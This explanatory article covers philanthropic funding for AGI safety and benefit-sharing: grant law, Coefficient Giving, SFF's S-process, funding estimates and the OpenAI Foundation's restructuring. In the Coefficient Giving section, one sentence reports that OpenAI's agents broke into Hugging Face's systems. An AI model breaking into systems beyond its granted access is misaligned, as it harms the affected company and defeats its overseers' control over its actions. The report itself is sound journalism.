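# Philanthropic funding for the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence and for sharing its benefits

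## How philanthropy for advanced AI works

Philanthropy for advanced artificial intelligence is money that foundations, wealthy individuals and AI companies give away to influence how the technology affects society. Some of it goes to lowering the chance that advanced AI causes large and lasting harm, and some to spreading the benefits, such as new medicines or a share of the income AI generates, to people who neither own nor work for the companies that build it. The donors range from independent grantmakers to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT. The foundation is the largest US charity by assets, according to a tax filing reported in December 2026.

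### AGI and the risks donors worry about

Much of this giving concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Funders and researchers define AGI differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that do better than humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires an AI to match the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's thinking, as measured by the test batteries that psychologists give to people. A system might take over most paid office work and still fail a test of long-term memory, so a promise to share wealth "after AGI" would fall due at different times under the two definitions. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published principles that focus less on a future AGI and more on the present, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines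 its mission* (2026).

Long-term risk means harm from advanced AI that would be lasting or irreversible. The usual example is permanent loss of human control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can correct them or switch them off. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, put loss of control among "catastrophic and existential risks", whose consequences would be widespread and hard to reverse. They also acknowledge that the conditions that could trigger such a catastrophe are still poorly understood, which makes it hard for a donor to know whether a grant has lowered the risk.

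Systemic risk is harm that arises across a society or economy rather than from one product. Mass job loss is an example, since no single chatbot would cause it and recalling one would not reverse it. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 papers and sorts the systemic risks found in them into 13 categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists labour market impacts as systemic and treats loss of control separately, as a kind of malfunction.

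The European Union's AI Act has a narrower legal definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) divides the risks the act mentions into four groups: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful bias. Job loss is not among them. Two funders can therefore both say they work on systemic risk and have almost no grants in common. Long-term and systemic risk also overlap, since a permanent concentration of power would be both.

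### Why donors pay for work that others underfund

The main economic argument for this kind of giving is that safety research and open data are public goods. Many people can use a public good at once without using it up, and its provider cannot easily exclude those who did not pay. Suppose a dataset costs $10 million to produce and would save each of 20 drug companies $2 million. Together they would save $40 million, four times the cost, but no single company has reason to spend $10 million to save $2 million. Each would rather wait for another to pay. The dataset will not be produced unless the companies reach a deal or an outsider pays for it.

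*Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) argues for the OpenAI Foundation's science grants on the grounds that some datasets of great public value may never exist, because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them. Safety research has the same problem, since a published method for detecting deception in an AI model helps every developer, including the competitors of whoever paid for it.

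The argument is weaker for safety work that companies have a commercial reason to do themselves, such as stopping their chatbots from giving wrong or abusive answers that would drive customers away. They have much less reason to pay for an outside body that might find fault with their models. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay on the OpenAI Foundation's website, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba grants that AI companies already spend heavily on model safety. He sees a lack of independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and research that advances the whole field. However, an evaluator that depends on grants from the foundation, which has a large stake in OpenAI, is not obviously independent of the company.

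Governments pay for some public goods out of taxes. But long-term risk falls largely on future people, who cannot buy safety research or vote for a government that would. Elected officials answer to people alive now, many of whom have more pressing wants. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A donor risks less by acting early, because a failed research grant wastes only money and some people's time, whereas a bad law can bind a whole industry for years.

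Donors may still choose badly. Future people can't vote on a foundation's decisions either, and the donors who speak for them do so without their authorization.

### Two aims that can come apart

The OpenAI Foundation describes its AI Resilience program as work on ["maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks"](OpenAI Foundation).

A single grant may reduce the risks of AI or share its benefits without doing both. Mahajan and Trefethen describe a grant to OpenADMET, a project that will build open datasets and run blinded prediction contests on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules. About 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because these properties are hard to predict, so better predictions could bring more medicines to patients. That would spread a benefit of AI widely, but it would not help keep AI systems under human control. A grant to test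 whether a model deceives its users may lower a risk without giving anyone new medicines or income.

The aims can also conflict. Zaremba warns that tools that speed up biological research could make it easier to create dangerous pathogens. A funder of such tools may then have to pay for defenses against their misuse.

### How a grant travels

A grant begins with a source of money, such as a family fortune, a company's profits or a block of shares. Shares make the budget uncertain because their value changes with the company's. The funder then sets a strategy. For their health data program, Mahajan and Trefethen look for data that are scarce, measure something directly, or connect several steps of a biological process.

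Next the funder finds recipients, either through an open call, in which anyone eligible may apply, or by invitation. An open call can reach groups that the staff have never heard of, but many hours go into applications that fail. Invitations are quicker and favor people the funder already knows. Staff or outside reviewers assess the proposals, and a board or an officer with delegated authority approves some of them. The funder then pays the grants at once or in instalments. Finally, the funder evaluates what the money achieved. A funder that skips this step has little basis for changing its strategy.

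The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund, which supports US community nonprofits, went through most of these stages publicly. OpenAI promised $50 million in July 2025. After an open call, the foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 organizations that December and later announced the remaining $9.5 million, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. It committed another $50 million for 2026 and opened applications on June 15. It named 163 recipients on October 1, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). That works out to about $307,000 each.

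These grants were unrestricted, so recipients may spend the money on anything within their missions. A legal aid office could use it for rent, salaries or software, and recipients are free to choose any AI product or none. Unrestricted money suits organizations that know their own needs better than a distant funder does, but it makes evaluation harder because the funder cannot easily trace a result to its grant.

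Some recipients pass money on to others, which is called regranting. This lets a funder reach small groups that it could not assess itself, and leaves the choice of final recipients to someone else. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, released a ruling on a foundation that planned to fund two foreign charities, which would then make their own grants without the foundation controlling their choices. According to Ezel's *Private Letter Ruling 202531009* (2025), a plain-language summary, the foundation would vet the two charities beforehand, sign written agreements, require separate accounts and collect reports. The IRS accepted the grants as charitable spending.

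Announcements often blur three stages of a gift. Money is pledged when a funder announces it as an aim, approved when the funder formally grants it to a named recipient, and paid when it reaches the recipient's account. The amounts at each stage can differ greatly. The OpenAI Foundation had pledged $25 billion by December 2025 without giving a timetable, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted in *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). Some months later, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was "finalizing" more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, which means they were not yet approved. Those grants equal about half of one percent of the pledge.

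### Legal forms and the 5 percent rule

US tax law divides 501(c)(3) charities into private foundations and public charities. The IRS's *EO operational requirements* distinguishes them mainly by how much the public takes part. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company, answers to a small group of people and makes grants to others. Public charities include churches, schools, hospitals and organizations that raise money from many sources. A charity can qualify as public if more than a third of its support normally comes from gifts, grants and its charitable activities, and no more than a third comes from investments. The IRS presumes a charity is a private foundation unless it qualifies as something else. Private foundations face stricter rules because they are less open to public scrutiny.

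The best known of those rules sets a minimum payout. The IRS takes the market value of a foundation's assets, excluding those used directly for its charitable work, such as its offices. It subtracts any debt incurred to buy the included assets and starts from 5 percent of the remainder. A foundation with $1 billion in investments and no such debt starts from $50 million a year. The foundation may then subtract certain taxes, and must add back items such as grants that recipients have returned. The market value is a 12-month average, as the Council on Foundations explains in *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*, so a brief jump in a share price has limited effect.

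The foundation has until the end of the following year to pay. If it falls short, it owes a 30 percent tax on the missing amount, and a further 100 percent if it does not make up the shortfall within 90 days of an IRS notice. Reasonable administrative costs count toward the total, but pledges generally do not, because the IRS's *Qualifying distributions* requires cash accounting. As an exception, a foundation may set money aside for certain major projects for up to 60 months.

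The 5 percent payout rule applies to ordinary private foundations, but not to public charities or to private operating foundations, which spend most of their resources on running their own programs. The 5 percent is a minimum, and a foundation whose investments earn more than that can meet it every year and still grow. This pace suits a donor who wants to give forever, but it is a poor fit for one who believes the decisive years for AI are near.

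Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout. A donor irrevocably gives money or shares to a charity, which holds them in a separate account. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The charity has legal control, but the Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022) reports general agreement that donors' recommendations determine nearly all grants. Average payouts look high, at 23.8 percent of assets in fiscal year 2020, but in one study of 2,600 accounts at Michigan community foundations, 35 percent paid out nothing that year. The study left out the big national sponsors, which hold most of the money. A donor to AI work who uses such a fund may therefore complete a gift for tax purposes years before any working charity receives the money.

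A public benefit corporation is a business, not a charity. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both take this form. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. The law does not require the company to give away any money. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue under this provision over how directors strike the balance. They need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

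### Four questions to ask of any funder

Legal form settles only part of how a funder behaves, and four questions bring out most of the rest.

- **Where does the money come from?** A foundation that holds shares in an AI company grows richer as that company succeeds, which may color its view of the risks.
- **Who decides?** The answer may be a founder, a board, professional staff or a panel of outsiders, and the people with legal authority are not always the ones who make the choice.
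- **What does the money pay for?** Sums that funders have approved or paid are better evidence here than mission statements or pledges.
- **Whom does the funder consult, and with what effect?** A funder can hold hearings and ignore them. Under participatory grantmaking, by contrast, the people whom the grants affect have a share in the decision itself.

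## Independent funders: Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Most early work on the long-term risks of AI was funded by a few people who had made their money elsewhere in technology. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, the former journalist Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until 2025. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Coefficient Giving's professional staff mostly look for projects themselves, while SFF has a temporary panel rate applicants numerically and uses software to turn the ratings into proposed grants.

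### From the first open call to the FTX collapse

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held an open call for research on keeping AI beneficial. Elon Musk funded the $10 million program, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The institute received almost 300 proposals. Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015) announced that, after expert review, 37 teams had won about $7 million for three years of work in computer science, law, policy and economics. The average award was about $190,000 a team. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* described the program as the first of its kind.

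The field was still tiny in 2017. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending that year. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory. The annual payment of $10 million exceeded the estimate for the whole field, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as safety work.

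The grant also gave Open Philanthropy a role in OpenAI's governance. According to *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the laboratory's safety work with one other director. When Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four remaining directors.

The grant drew immediate criticism. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that OpenAI had little need of the money and mainly gained the endorsement of a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. In a later online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one reply credited Karnofsky with pressing OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The same reply rejected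 the idea that OpenAI might never have existed without the grant, and conceded that it is hard to show what any one director changed. Every grant that buys influence has this problem, because the funder cannot observe what would have been decided without it. Research grants are easier to assess because the funder can at least count the papers they produced.

The next large funder, the FTX Future Fund, lasted nine months. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched it in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and reached $132 million, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. On November 11, 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's team announced that it had resigned and that the fund would probably be unable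 to honor many of its grants (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2023).

Some recipients had hired people in expectation of approved grants that were never paid. Others had received their money but did not know whether they could keep it, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover transfers made in the two years before the filing, and every Future Fund grant fell within that period. Some tried to return their grants before anyone could order them to, since the money might have belonged to defrauded customers.

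FTX's collapse damaged AI work broadly but unevenly. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, including $500 million to Anthropic. The remaining $30 million or so was spread over dozens of groups, many of them small and with few other donors.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost their FTX funding (*Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*). This rescued some projects but left the field more dependent on one donor. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) found that grantmaking then declined for several years across effective altruism, the movement of donors and researchers who try to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Spending on AI safety has since risen far above its old level.

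### How Coefficient Giving chooses causes

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. It chooses which problems to work on by their importance (how many people a problem affects and how badly), neglectedness (how little others already spend on it), and tractability (how much progress extra money would buy).

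A common way to make the test precise is to multiply three quantities:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The terms stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the intermediate units cancel. Neglectedness is the easiest to measure. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10 percent in a field that has $10 million a year, and by 0.1 percent in one that has $1 billion. If the fields are otherwise equal, the money does a hundred times as much good in the smaller one.

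This explains why donors who used the test came to AI so early. But if philanthropic spending on AI safety was somewhere near $9 million in 2017 and $566 million in 2025, an extra dollar now increases the field's resources by about one-sixtieth of the percentage it did then. To justify giving more, a donor has to believe that the test's other two terms have grown. That is plausible, because powerful AI looks closer than it did in 2017 and researchers can now run experiments on capable models where they once had only theory. But the estimate of importance depends on a guess about the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and doubling that guess doubles the test's result.

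### Coefficient Giving's AI grants

Coefficient Giving's Navigating Transformative AI Fund supports technical safety research, AI governance and policy work, and efforts to train people and build organizations, according to Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. Good Ventures and more than 20 other philanthropists contribute to the fund, according to the grant listing site Granted AI.

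In 2025 the fund made 189 grants totaling $324.3 million, an average of about $1.7 million each. A second fund, for global catastrophic risks in general, made 43 grants totaling $85 million. These figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a platform that also makes grants. For 2026, Coefficient Giving has allocated $1 billion to catastrophic risks, which include engineered pandemics as well as AI.

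It is harder to say how much of the $1 billion has reached recipients. By the start of November 2026, the two funds had listed 88 grants for the year, worth about $287 million. The public list leaves out some of the largest awards, including $160 million to an organization called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Adding these two awards brings the total to about $517 million, roughly half of the allocation, with two months of the year left.

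*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because Redwood relies on grants from Coefficient Giving, it is freer to displease OpenAI than a paid contractor would be.

Staff usually find grants through their own research, but the organization also runs open calls on specific subjects. Its AI governance call accepted applications from universities, nonprofits, companies and individuals anywhere in the world, on subjects that included legal liability for AI and analysis of how AI might cause harm. The call closed on January 25, 2026. According to a notice reproduced by Granted AI, staff would spend more time identifying gaps themselves and less on that call.

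Two funding calls remained open in November 2026, one for training and other capacity building and one for events on catastrophic risks. Applicants were promised decisions within three months. Through a newer program, Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving is looking for founders to start AI safety organizations from a list of ideas it wants to see happen. Funding ranges from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for an organization ready to grow.

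Some of this money goes to sharing the benefits of AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10 million to $30 million call for work to ensure that advances in AI improve health in low- and middle-income countries. The call covered research, policy and implementation work but excluded projects to build new AI health tools. It is worth at most 3 percent of the sum allocated to catastrophic risks.

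### How the S-process works

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Tallinn designed it with four others, including the researcher Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that builds websites and venues for people working on AI risk. SFF recommends grants, which the donors then make.

1. An organization fills in an application that is open all year. The form also requests a Speculation Grant, a fast grant that any of about 40 people can approve from a personal budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. An applicant that wins one is guaranteed consideration in the next full round.
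2. The donors agree on a panel of four to twelve "recommenders", who read the applications.
3. Each recommender gives every applicant a marginal utility function, which is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve slopes downward, because a group's first $100,000 usually matters more than its tenth.
4. The recommenders meet, argue and revise their curves.
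5. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much it is worth to let each of them direct another dollar.
6. Software combines all the curves, simulates different ways of delegating the money, and proposes an amount for every applicant.
7. The donor adjusts the amounts and decides. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, donors always have the final say.

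As a simplified example of the arithmetic, suppose a donor has $400,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. They take turns directing $100,000 at a time. The three applicants are a laboratory, a policy group and a training course. The table lists how much good each recommender thinks a dollar would do as part of an applicant's first, second or third $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values | Grant if they take turns | Grant if software averages their values |
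|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Policy group | 5, 3, 1 | 6, 4, 2 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Training course | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 5, 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory, a grant she values at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to the course, a grant he values at 9. On her second turn, Ana gives the laboratory another $100,000 because she values that at 6 and the policy group's first $100,000 at 5. Ben prefers giving the policy group its first $100,000, which he values at 6, to giving the course more money, which he values at 5.

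The last column shows what happens if the software averages the two sets of numbers and spends the $400,000 wherever the average is highest. The policy group now comes out ahead, although it is nobody's favorite, and the laboratory loses half its money because Ben sees no value in it. Taking turns protects a project that one person loves and another dismisses, as SFF intends. SFF's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021) notes that the results favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them agree on.

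The donor can also test other ways of delegating. If Ana directed all $400,000, the laboratory and the policy group would get $200,000 each and the course would get nothing. If Ben directed it all, the laboratory would get nothing. The donor can compare these outcomes and decide how far to trust each adviser before granting any money.

Recommenders gain nothing by inflating all their scores, because each directs a limited share of the money and only the relative scores matter. They might still try to shift costs onto each other. Ben could pretend to see no value in the policy group, hoping that Ana would fund it so he could spend all his money on the course. In this example the trick fails because Ana prefers to give the laboratory a second $100,000, which leaves the policy group with nothing.

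Real rounds use both methods. Since 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has included a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated panelist whose curves are the average of everyone else's. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each grant by source of support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, was recommended $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from one three-person group of panelists and nothing came from the simulated average. The simulated average supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a safety research organization.

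### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

SFF divides its panelists into tracks. Main Track panelists consider the whole field, while those on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks look for work that protects those values. Tallinn was the only donor in the 2025 round, and Moskovitz joined him in 2026. SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants in the main 2026 round, according to Manifund, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. SFF had predicted $14 million to $28 million. In its first round, in late 2019, it distributed $2.01 million, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

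SFF recommended $34.33 million in funding in its 2025 round, but when it announced the results, recipients had received only $6.15 million of that, all through Speculation Grants. Another $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if a recipient raises money from other donors. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about 86 percent of the 2025 total was for work on AI.

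The 2026 round also showed that grant decisions depend on more than the algorithm. SFF's operating company asked nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, and later had to clarify that they had no power to approve or veto anything. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the round's process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". Some applicants whom the panelists wanted to fund did not receive a recommendation. In October SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent researcher, over public statements that it called objectionable and contrary to its values. The curves and simulations make the panelists' judgments easier to compare, but applicants still need the approval of the fund's managers and its funders.

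### How much philanthropy spends on AI safety

Nobody keeps official accounts of the field. The best recent estimate is Manifund's, last updated on November 1, 2026. Its rows add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
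| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

Longview advises wealthy donors and directs most of its money by recommending grants for them to make. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also works on animal welfare. Astralis pools money from European and other donors.

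Manifund built the estimate one funder at a time. For funders that publish their grants, such as Coefficient Giving, the digest adds up the relevant ones. For others, it relies on blog posts, job advertisements and private messages. Longview's $200 million, for example, comes from a hiring page that has since disappeared, and the figure for Astralis comes from an archived job posting.

The 2025 total is much more reliable than the 2026 total because most of it consists of published grants, whereas much of the 2026 total consists of plans. The $1 billion for Coefficient Giving includes catastrophic risks other than AI. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess, because the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November. Some money is also counted twice, once when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on. Spending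 has clearly grown a great deal, but probably by less than the threefold increase the totals imply.

The digest also leaves out government programs, AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, and gifts in kind, such as the $250 million worth of computing power that the chipmaker Nvidia promised to British researchers over five years. It counts only the money donors give, which is much less than society as a whole spends on making AI safe.

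### Do a few donors set the agenda?

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the 2025 total. Funding is even more concentrated than that figure suggests, because the same people give to several funds. Moskovitz funded 46 percent of SFF's main round in 2026. He and Tallinn are also among the donors to Lightcone Commons, a new fund run by Habryka. It uses a faster version of the S-process and expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

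Small grants for newcomers follow the same pattern. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 of them a year, but it made 20 in 2025 and closed in 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, has largely taken over that role and has made more than 1,200 small grants. Coefficient Giving gave it $25.6 million in 2025.

The community is small and funders also share judges, so an applicant who fails to persuade one funder will often meet the same people at the next. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, served on SFF's 2025 panel and are evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, was also on the 2025 panel, and MIRI received one of the largest recommendations that year. There is no sign of favoritism in the published figures, since the track on which Soares and Bourgon sat accounted for only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.6 million.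 The FTX Future Fund had closer ties to some recipients. Fortune (2022) reported that it gave $15 million to Longview, which listed the fund's chief executive as an adviser.

Concentration matters more because the big funders also say what work they want, rather than only choosing the best proposals they receive. Tallinn publishes his priorities, which include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Project Tailwind starts from Coefficient Giving's own list of organizations that ought to exist. Neither list includes the idea that the whole approach is mistaken.

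EA Funds (2026), which replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, argues that open applications turn up "projects nobody thought to ask for" and expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to such projects. Coefficient Giving's reason for moving staff away from its governance call is that some critical gaps will remain unless somebody actively works to fill them. This is a fair point, since an open call cannot fund a project that nobody has proposed. However, the case for open calls is strongest for the largest funder. If Coefficient Giving overlooks a good idea, most of the field's money is no longer available for it, whereas another funder may support an idea that a small fund overlooks.

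SFF has gone further in giving power to people who disagree. It separates its panelists into tracks, protects projects that only one panelist champions, and uses matching pledges partly to bring in other donors. It also publishes further recommendations for anyone who wants to fund what Tallinn did not. These measures have had a mixed effect on where the money goes. In 2025 the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million, which was 5 percent of the total and less than SFF had expected. Its share rose to 13 percent in 2026. SFF had predicted that the Freedom Track would direct $2 million to $4 million in 2026, but the donors gave it $31 million to direct, about half of that year's total. More kinds of people now advise SFF, but two men decide how much money each track directs.

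The funders' best defense is that they did not displace other donors. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had attracted little money from new donors. If Moskovitz and Tallinn had given less for the sake of balance, the field would have been smaller and not obviously more diverse.

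That is starting to change. Astralis says it has well over a dozen donors and that none dominates. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a new AI safety fund that accepts applications from anywhere. These sums are still small compared with Coefficient Giving's.

Having more donors does not by itself make a funder independent of the AI industry. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and the organization now called Macroscopic also invested. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving said that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. The policy covers such investments by both Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Astralis applies a stricter rule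 to its own funding and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites a range of $37 billion to $100 billion a year for all causes and cautions that only part of it would reach AI safety. Many of the likely donors at Anthropic already have ties to effective altruism, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), so the number of donors could grow a lot without adding much variety in their beliefs.

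Stan objects that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". For now this is more a prediction than a description, since the money that paid for Redwood came mainly from Facebook. But Coefficient Giving has already raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, citing the growth it expects in future funding.

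## The OpenAI Foundation: its stake in OpenAI and its control of the company

Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in shares, and rights to more shares, in OpenAI, which the foundation also controls. The New York Times obtained the foundation's 2025 tax filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the main figures. The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, or $167 billion in all. It received these shares and rights in October 2025 in exchange for its claim on the future profits of OpenAI's business, which it had controlled for years.

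### What the profit cap promised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, under the nonprofit's control, to raise money for research. OpenAI capped the returns of investors in the subsidiary, setting the cap at 100 times the investment for its first backers. Everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

Few companies ever return a hundred times what their investors put in, so the nonprofit could ordinarily expect little from the cap. But if AGI made OpenAI richer than any company before it, most of the gains would go to the nonprofit, whose mission was to benefit all of humanity, and its board would decide how to use them.

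The nonprofit also had powers that did not depend on profit. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring plan, says that the nonprofit had management control of the subsidiary and the right to govern any AGI that OpenAI built. Microsoft, a major investor, had rights to OpenAI's other technology but not to AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have kept AGI off the market if it thought that best for humanity.

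### The fight over the restructuring

OpenAI came to see this structure as an obstacle to raising capital. In December 2024 it proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself, while the nonprofit hired staff and did charitable work in health care, education and science. Press reports put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion, which was between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation. The nonprofit would have lost its control of the company and its claim to profits above the cap.

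Two state attorneys general could challenge the plan in court. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, and attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of their beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and coordinated it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

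In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) dismissed the petition as full of "serious misconceptions". But ten days before sending that reply, the company had changed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, though it would still remove the profit caps. In September Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, announced in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion.

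### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC.

The foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, called Class N shares, rather than through the size of its stake. Under the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025), only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors as long as the foundation holds them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, or weaken the Class N rights. In principle, the foundation could sell all its ordinary shares to pay for grants and still choose the company's board.

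The company's directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests on most matters, but they must consider only the mission on safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to fix a model's problems or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

OpenAI accepted continuing supervision as well. It must give California 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or a change in the company's mission, and pay for any experts Bonta hires to review the change. Members of the foundation's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available to meet it every quarter. The agreement ends only if both sides consent.

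The foundation also gets free use of the company's staff, models and research where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the foundation needs, its board decides.

Even so, the foundation has less power than the old nonprofit. It has no separate right to govern AGI, and outside safety matters it controls the company mainly by choosing directors. Other shareholders can remove those directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. At the recapitalization the foundation held 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders have 74 percent of the votes, more than enough to remove a director the foundation wants to keep. The foundation would choose the replacement, but each share it sells makes a removal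 vote harder to defeat.

OpenAI also agreed that the company would follow its 2018 charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

### What replaced the cap

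The foundation received ordinary shares and a warrant in place of its claim to profits above the cap. The shares were worth about $130 billion at the time, and their value rises and falls as other shareholders' does.

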